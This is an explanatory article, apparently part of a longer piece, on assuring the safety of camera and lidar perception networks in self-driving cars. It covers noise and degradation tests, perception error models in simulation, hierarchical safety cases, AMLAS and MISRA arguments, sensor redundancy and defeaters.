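Whiteside described another test that needs no labels. Engineers turn a small share of an image's pixels black or white at random, gradually increase that share to about 10%, and rerun the network each time. Usually the box around a vehicle stays roughly where it was, because the network doesn't depend on such fine detail. But for some objects, a little noise makes the detection vanish or change shape sharply. Five found this with dark vans against dark backgrounds, and with pedestrians leaning on a pole or standing in front of something else vertical.

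The test can expose a weakness even when the network was right about the original picture. Engineers could record the share of noisy pixels at which each detection disappears. A pedestrian the network stops detecting at 1% would then deserve attention, while a car it still detects at 10% probably would not. Whiteside uses detections that disappear at low noise levels as another leading indicator.

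Cameras seldom degrade in this way, however. A scratch affects one part of every picture, a knock shifts the whole view, and poor light darkens it. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) instead derive requirements from the ways real cameras deteriorate. Their team, led from the University of York, starts with an existing list of 30 factors in five groups: manufacturing variation, ageing, use, environment and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. They keep the factors that alter the brightness or position of pixels and give each one two or three states. A scratch, for instance, may be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.

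They then combine the states within each group and remove impossible combinations, which leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Each situation becomes a condition on a safety requirement. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions under all the conditions in a given row of the table.

The five groups contain 252 situations in all, but a real camera can have problems from several groups at once, and combining all five gives about 81 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work and have not yet tested the method in experiments. Their list leaves out reflections that create ghost objects, so it might well have missed Whiteside's lens flare. Random noise is still an easy way to find objects that a network barely recognises, but a network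 that performs well under random noise may still fail when the lens is dirty.

### Repairing the general weakness

When a network fails on a picture, Whiteside wants engineers to fix the general problem. Labelling the picture and adding it to the training set will almost certainly make the network get that one picture right next time. To fix the general problem, engineers first work out what made the picture hard, such as a dark object on a dark background. They then retrain the network to remove that weakness and keep examples of it as a regression test that every later version has to pass.

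The diagnosis is difficult because a network's output comes without an explanation. The detector might have missed a van at dusk because of the van's paint, its angle or a wet lens, and engineers may have to vary these one at a time to find the cause. Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, describes setting priorities by estimating where a perception error would be most dangerous, then generating more training data for those situations and penalising errors there more heavily.

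Regression tests are necessary because a repair to a network can worsen its performance elsewhere. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading inputs, can make a network more robust. Whiteside co-wrote *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for robust training that *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* suggests as a way to improve Five's planning network. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary data or make the network less robust to other disturbances.

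They also warn about leakage between training and test data. If one video frame is in the training set and the almost identical next frame is in the regression test, the network can pass without having learned anything general. Even a separate test set loses some of its value each time developers use it to choose between versions, so they also need fresh recordings.

### How certain the network is

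If a network also gave an estimate of its uncertainty, the planner could keep a larger gap when that estimate was high. Whiteside described a way to get this estimate using dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. Engineers run the same picture through the network many times, with different units off each time. If the output barely changes, the uncertainty is fairly low.

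For T passes that give distances d₁ to d_T with average d̄, one measure of uncertainty is the spread

s = √[(1/T) Σ(dₜ − d̄)²].

Passes that give 19, 20 and 21 metres have a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, while passes that give 12, 20 and 28 metres have the same average but a standard deviation of 6.5 metres. The method takes a lot of computation, because 30 passes per picture at 20 pictures a second means running the network 600 times a second.

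Whiteside warned that such estimates can be meaningless, because a network can give extremely high confidence to a completely wrong answer. All the passes use parts of one network trained on one set of data, so they may all make the same mistake. Abrecht and colleagues add that the usual class scores assume every object belongs to one of the classes the network was trained to recognise. A car will eventually encounter an object outside those classes.

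In one small comparison, Innes and Ramamoorthy found no benefit from a more elaborate treatment of uncertainty. They trained several models to predict which vehicles a camera-based detector would miss. A Bayesian network, which learns a range of possible settings instead of a single one, scored 0.726, and an ordinary small network scored 0.777, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They suggest that the test pictures may have been too similar to the training pictures for the Bayesian network to show an advantage. Whiteside responds to unreliable confidence by never depending on a single network.

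### Modelling perception errors in simulation

Simulation can place a weak detection in a situation where it matters. But simulating light, radar reflections and sensors in detail takes a lot of computation, and a simulator that gives the planner the true position of every object leaves out perception's mistakes. Five addressed this with a perception error model, which imitates a detector's mistakes, as in the simulations by Innes and Ramamoorthy. *Performance Testing for Robotic Systems* (Redford and Sadeghi, 2022) is a patent application for the idea.

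Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) published the experiments in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*. They ran a lidar detector in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and matched its detections to the true objects. They then trained a small network to predict whether the detector would find an object and how far off the reported position would be, using facts such as the object's position, its size and how much of it was hidden.

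In the first experiment, a car follows a faster vehicle that suddenly changes lane and reveals a parked car. With perfect perception, the following car never used more than 9% of its braking power. With either the real detector or the error model, it braked fully, and at the same moment. When random errors were added to the true positions and speeds but no objects were missed, it used only 38% of its braking power. In this scenario, missed detections mattered more than errors in position and speed. The error model also cut the computing time per frame from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds, although the detector would have run much faster on a graphics processor than on the laptop chip used in the experiment.

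The second experiment covered many urban and motorway scenarios, with a different detector:

| | Real detector | Error model | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |
| Median time between collisions | 41 seconds | 63 seconds | 471 seconds |

The error model's results were close to the real detector's for the number of collisions but less close for the time between them. The error model cannot produce false detections, whereas the real detector sometimes identified street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner. For the same reason, the error model could not have reproduced Five's phantom traffic lights. The detector's lidar data also came from CARLA, so the experiment shows that the error model imitates the detector in the simulator,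 but doesn't show that either would behave the same way on a road.

Innes and Ramamoorthy went further by training their error model on a detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in real photographs. Without their adaptive sampling, estimating a crash probability μ to within a relative error ε takes about 1/(με²) simulations. For a one-in-10,000 crash and 1% precision, that is 100 million. (Ramamoorthy's lecture puts it at a trillion, which does not follow from the formula.)

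Their tiny estimate for the braking scenario assumes that, given the error model's inputs, each frame's error is independent of the last. But if a detector misses 1% of vans because it never detects dark ones on dark backgrounds, the chance of missing a van in 20 successive frames is 1%, not the 10⁻⁴⁰ that independent errors would give. Innes and Ramamoorthy expect a company to employ annotators to record more of the relevant factors, such as time of day and reflections. Whoever builds an error model therefore needs the results of Whiteside's failure search, because the model can reproduce a weakness only if its inputs include the cause.

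### Generated scenes

Five is now working on more realistic pictures for simulation. Awan (2026) reported the project in August in *Gaussian scene reconstruction and AI to be used to accelerate AV simulation*. Zenzic, which brings British industry and government together on automated transport, says the project combines two techniques. Gaussian scene reconstruction turns pictures of a real place into a photorealistic 3D environment that a simulator can display efficiently. Diffusion models, a kind of generative AI, then vary the lighting, weather and other conditions. Five intends the tool first for cars that need an alert driver or drive themselves only some of the time, and eventually for training and validating vehicles that need no driver.

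With generated pictures, testers could run the real network instead of a model of its errors, so the results could include phantom objects. They could also take a junction recorded in July and show it in low winter sun. There is already evidence that reconstructed scenes help with training. Andreas Geiger reported in September 2026 that further training in reconstructed dangerous scenarios cut collisions by 45%, according to *Talks*, published by the autonomous-driving research group KE:SAI.

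Geiger also presented a test with 30 objects and 70 scenarios that were not in the training data of leading driving networks. The networks did much worse than on familiar routes and did not respond to new obstacles, having apparently memorised how to avoid the old ones. A generator helps only if somebody thinks to request the missing object or condition and the generator can draw it convincingly. A diffusion model trained on few examples of flare in a particular lens may produce a sunset without the false traffic lights that the flare creates. Before developers count generated miles as evidence, they need to recreate real drives with the generator and check that the network makes the same mistakes in the real and generated versions.

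## Combining the evidence in one safety argument

A safety case for perception has to connect many documents, including the contract, records of the training data, test results and reports of failures on the road. Whiteside worked on organising safety arguments before he worked on cars. During an internship at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, he and Ewen Denney developed hierarchical safety cases, whose parts readers can collapse and expand. They did this because safety cases can be very long. Denney and Whiteside (2012), in *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, give the example of a medium-sized North Sea production platform, whose safety case is typically 490 to 660 pages long.

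They built on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that links safety claims (goals) to the reasoning (strategies), context and evidence that support them. They added nodes that contain other nodes:

- A hierarchical goal hides a chain of goals beneath a single claim.
- A hierarchical strategy groups several steps of reasoning and shows only the goals that still need support.
- A hierarchical evidence node hides a finished piece of argument, in which every path ends in evidence.

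### The rules for folding

Denney and Whiteside worked with Ganesh Pai, also at NASA Ames, on the full mathematical treatment, *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases*. The paper defines an ordinary safety case as ⟨N, l, →⟩: a set of nodes, a label giving each node's type, and the arrows between them. The arrows form a tree with a goal at the top, and only goals and strategies can have outgoing arrows. A goal cannot point directly to another goal, and a strategy cannot point directly to evidence or to another strategy.

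A hierarchical safety case adds the relation n < n′, meaning that node n is inside node n′. It has to meet five further conditions:

1. An arrow coming from outside a folded node ends at that node, not at something inside it.
2. An arrow starts only from a node that contains nothing, so a reader who opens the folded node can see which step produced each remaining goal.
3. No node is both inside another node and below it in the argument.
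4. Each folded node has a single starting point.
5. The type of a folded node matches its contents. It counts as evidence only if the argument inside is complete and leaves no goals to support elsewhere.

Software unfolds the argument into ordinary GSN by keeping only the nodes that contain no other nodes and redirecting any arrow that ended at a folded node to the starting node inside it. Denney and colleagues call the result the skeleton, sk, and proved that it is always a well-formed safety case. They also proved that folding never changes the skeleton, so if h₂ is h₁ with one more folded node, then sk(h₁) = sk(h₂). They took the idea from hierarchical proofs, which makes it close to Whiteside's doctoral work on restructuring proofs while keeping them valid.

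Their example comes from a real aviation safety case and argues that a ground-based system can keep an uncrewed aircraft clear of other traffic. Folding reduced this part of the argument from 45 nodes to 6. One branch became an evidence node. A similar branch could become only a strategy, because its author had marked one step as unfinished and the software doesn't let authors present such work as evidence.

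An argument can follow these rules and still be wrong, for example by citing a test on the wrong roads as evidence. Folding also hides the context and assumptions inside a node, so a reader of the short version might not notice that a claim holds only in daylight. Denney and colleagues say that reviewers must still read the whole safety case. They expected folding to make that easier but did not test this with readers.

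### An argument for pedestrian detection

The argument below is a reconstruction that uses Whiteside's contract and most of his types of evidence. The wording, numbers and arrangement are not his.

Suppose a car drives itself at up to 30 mph on dry urban roads in daylight. Under the contract, once a pedestrian in the car's path is visible and less than 30 metres away, perception must report them within half a second, with a distance error of at most 1 metre. The car travels 6.7 metres in that half second, which leaves 23.3 metres. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the car needs a reported distance of 22.7 metres to stop, so the contract is just enough for a person standing in the road. Protecting someone who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead requires a different rule, which makes the car slow down beside parked vehicles.

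The top claim is that perception errors do not expose pedestrians to unreasonable risk while the car drives itself in its ODD. It depends on these claims:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Main standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | The ODD describes the roads and conditions of use, and the car responds safely when it leaves them | Route surveys, tests at the ODD's limits | ISO 21448 |
| Contract | The car avoids pedestrians whenever perception keeps the contract | Proofs and simulations of planning and braking | ISO 21448 for the limits, ISO 26262 for faults in the software and brakes |
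| Data | The recordings cover the people and conditions in the ODD, with accurate labels | Coverage counts, label checks | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Training | The developers chose a suitable network and training method | Development log, comparison of candidate networks | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Test results | The network keeps the contract often enough in every situation | Independent tests, noise tests, regression tests | ISO/PAS 8800 for the network, ISO 21448 for the whole car |
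| Monitoring in use | The developers find and correct new kinds of breach before they cause unacceptable harm | Breach rates, incident reports, restrictions on use | ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 |
| Equipment | Sensors and computers run the network as designed | Fault analysis, hardware tests | ISO 26262 |

A memory fault that corrupts the network's settings falls under ISO 26262. If the network never learned to recognise wheelchairs, the hazard comes under SOTIF, and ISO/PAS 8800 governs the work on the data and network that should have prevented it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) explains this division. The starting requirements for ISO/PAS 8800 come from vehicle analyses under the other two standards, and ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults.

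Developers still need a SOTIF analysis when a component has a low ISO 26262 rating. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Perception might wrongly classify a road as suitable. Under ISO 26262, they rated this risk below the lowest integrity level because the driver remains responsible, but their SOTIF analysis still found a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

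Whiteside's folding rules would apply directly to this argument. The data branch could close into one evidence node once every claim in it had support, but not if the developers still had no recordings of wheelchair users and marked the claim about them as undeveloped.

### Two published methods

The data, training and test claims closely follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a GSN template for developers to fill in. Another team has applied the method to a system that makes emergency stops for pedestrians.

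Their own worked example is a stop-sign detector. It must detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames, place them within 1.2 metres of their true position, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames. At 20 frames a second, the last limit allows a false detection about every five seconds, so the planning system cannot brake for a single detection.

Paterson and colleagues then replace all three limits with one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false detections and the overlap of boxes. This reintroduces the problem that Whiteside's contract avoids. A sign looks 1.5% larger at 80 metres than at 81.2 metres, so its boxes at the two distances would have an intersection over union of 97%. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, a box with excellent overlap can still break the 1.2-metre limit on distance error. Paterson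 and colleagues propose checking that boxes which fail the score also break the distance limit, but safety requires that boxes which break the distance limit fail the score.

AMLAS is more useful on data. It requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and it requires people outside the development team to assemble the verification data. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins' version uses a data set of about 52,000 pictures covering 43 classes of sign, but one picture of each class in each combination would take 74,304. Some combinations may be impossible, and Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, but completeness is harder to achieve for pedestrians, who also vary in clothing, posture and size.

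AMLAS concentrates on the learned component, whereas MISRA, an automotive consortium, starts from the whole vehicle. *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (Birch, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) organises MISRA's argument by whether the automated function is active and whether the car is inside the function's ODD. Each of the four combinations, and each change between them, needs a safety claim. The paper's example is a feature that drives in traffic jams. If visibility suddenly drops, the feature is active outside its ODD. It must detect this in time and then either hand over to an alert driver or bring the car to a safe state.

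The evidence for the pedestrian detector can therefore stop applying while the car is still moving. At 30 mph, a car that takes five seconds to recognise fog travels 67 metres in conditions its developers never tested. Developers following MISRA's argument must address those 67 metres, but it contains only high-level claims, so they would still need something like AMLAS for the network. In a later paper, *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), MISRA warns that even sound claims about the vehicle, its occupants and the road may not add up to safe transport. One organisation may rely on a false assumption about another, as when the developers of a detector tested at lit crossings wrongly assume that someone else will replace the bulbs.

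### Different sensors and plausibility monitors

Whiteside does not expect any of this evidence to justify relying on one network. He told Building Better Systems that a safety case is an argument that a system has enough barriers to stop a single failure from spreading. His barriers for perception are different kinds of sensor, and monitors that check whether the network's output is plausible. A monitor might check that an object labelled as a car has the proportions of a car and is moving at a reasonable speed.

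Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if a share β of each channel's misses has a common cause that defeats both, and p is the chance that one channel misses, the joint probability is about

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With β at 5%, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 1 in 20,000. The common cause makes joint misses about 50 times as frequent as they would be if the channels were independent. Improving both channels tenfold would reduce joint misses only tenfold, to about 1 in 200,000, rather than the hundredfold reduction that independent channels would give.

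The channels can fail together even without a shared defect. Strigini (2021) points out that engineers can often treat hardware faults as independent, but failures from imperfect machine learning occur with high probability in specific situations. Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult, perhaps because a pedestrian is mostly hidden, and each channel misses 5% of those. If each channel's overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, both channels miss about 1 pedestrian in 40,000, even if their errors are independent within each type of encounter.

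Developers can measure this dependence without waiting for millions of encounters by collecting 100 cases in which the camera missed a pedestrian and counting how many the lidar missed as well. The expected count is 0.1 if the misses are independent and about 5 if there is a 5% common cause. The check works only if people or other sensors find the pedestrians both channels missed, and pseudo ground truth made from the same recordings may leave them out.

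The benefit also depends on how the car combines the channels. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the car reacts when either channel reports a pedestrian, so it also brakes for false detections from either one. If it waits for both to agree, it rejects more false detections but misses about 2 pedestrians in 1,000, twice as many as with one channel. A cross-check like the one Five had against phantom traffic lights could also reject a real pedestrian.

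Plausibility monitors have a similar weakness. They can flag a car with impossible proportions but cannot assess an object that perception never reported, and a strict monitor might reject a pedestrian carrying a ladder. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a safety monitor design and argument templates for systems that include learned components. The safety argument also has to cover what happens after an alarm. Whiteside called this a different problem altogether, because a moving car cannot simply switch itself off, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash.

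### The safety cases Five helped to write

Five's road trials had another barrier, a safety driver at the wheel. *StreetWise* (2019), which the transport research company TRL wrote with Five's support, is the public summary of the safety case for Five's trials in the London boroughs of Croydon and Bromley. The route was about 7 miles each way, with a maximum speed limit of 30 mph. Five tested new features in simulation and on a proving ground before using them on the road, and its cars had several types of sensor. But the summary describes the safety driver as "the primary mitigation" for the risks of automated driving, with a test engineer in the passenger seat to watch the system.

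That was a reasonable argument for a trial, but it does not show that perception would be safe without the driver, and the summary sets no limits on perception errors. Anyone reusing the argument for a driverless car would have to replace the driver as the main barrier.

Five later contributed to proposals for cars with no driver. Britain's Department for Transport commissioned the study *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, with the University of York, TRL and Five. It covers passenger and goods vehicles that travel at up to 20 mph. Whiteside is one of its twelve listed contributors and the only one from Five.

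The team recommended that manufacturers and operators each submit a safety case report to the regulator, because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed set of tests. The manufacturer's report would cover the vehicle, and the operator's would cover its use on particular routes. Testing only in Greenwich and Coventry, for example, would not justify approval in Milton Keynes. The team took its objectives for machine learning from AMLAS. It also wanted developers to record a near miss whenever a car failed to detect a pedestrian who happened not to step into its path. This is the same idea as Whiteside's leading indicators.

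These were recommendations to the department, not its policy. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the aim that authorised self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detailed requirements to regulations.

### Arguing against the safety case

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, objected in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the people writing them set out to show that a system is safe, and people tend to find support for what they already believe. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

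Folding could make this bias worse. In an example about an uncrewed aircraft, Denney and Whiteside fold away two goals that the developer considered unimportant. That makes the diagram easier to read, but a biased developer is a poor judge of which goals matter.

One reply is to write the objections into the safety case. Supporters of this approach, including Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in their Assurance 2.0 method, call such objections defeaters. A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence for it or the reasoning that connects them. For the pedestrian detector, examples would be:

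- The network missed a person leaning on a pole 20 metres ahead, so it does not keep the contract.
- The test pictures include frames from the same videos as the training pictures, so the test score is too high.
- The network passed every test, but none took place in low sun, so the results do not cover the whole ODD.

The developers have to answer each defeater by refuting it, changing the car or weakening the claim. They could answer the last defeater by testing in low sun or by removing low sun from the ODD. Until they do, the claim remains in doubt, and a reviewer can see why.

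This partly answers Leveson, because it gives somebody the job of looking for faults and keeps known doubts from disappearing into a folded node. But authors can still choose objections they know they can refute, and refuting all of them doesn't address the objections nobody thought of. Before Five's cameras reported phantom traffic lights, nobody there would have written a defeater about lens flare. Outside reviewers would help with the first problem. Whiteside's search for harmless failures helps with the second, because each breach of the contract gives reviewers an objection that the developers did not choose.
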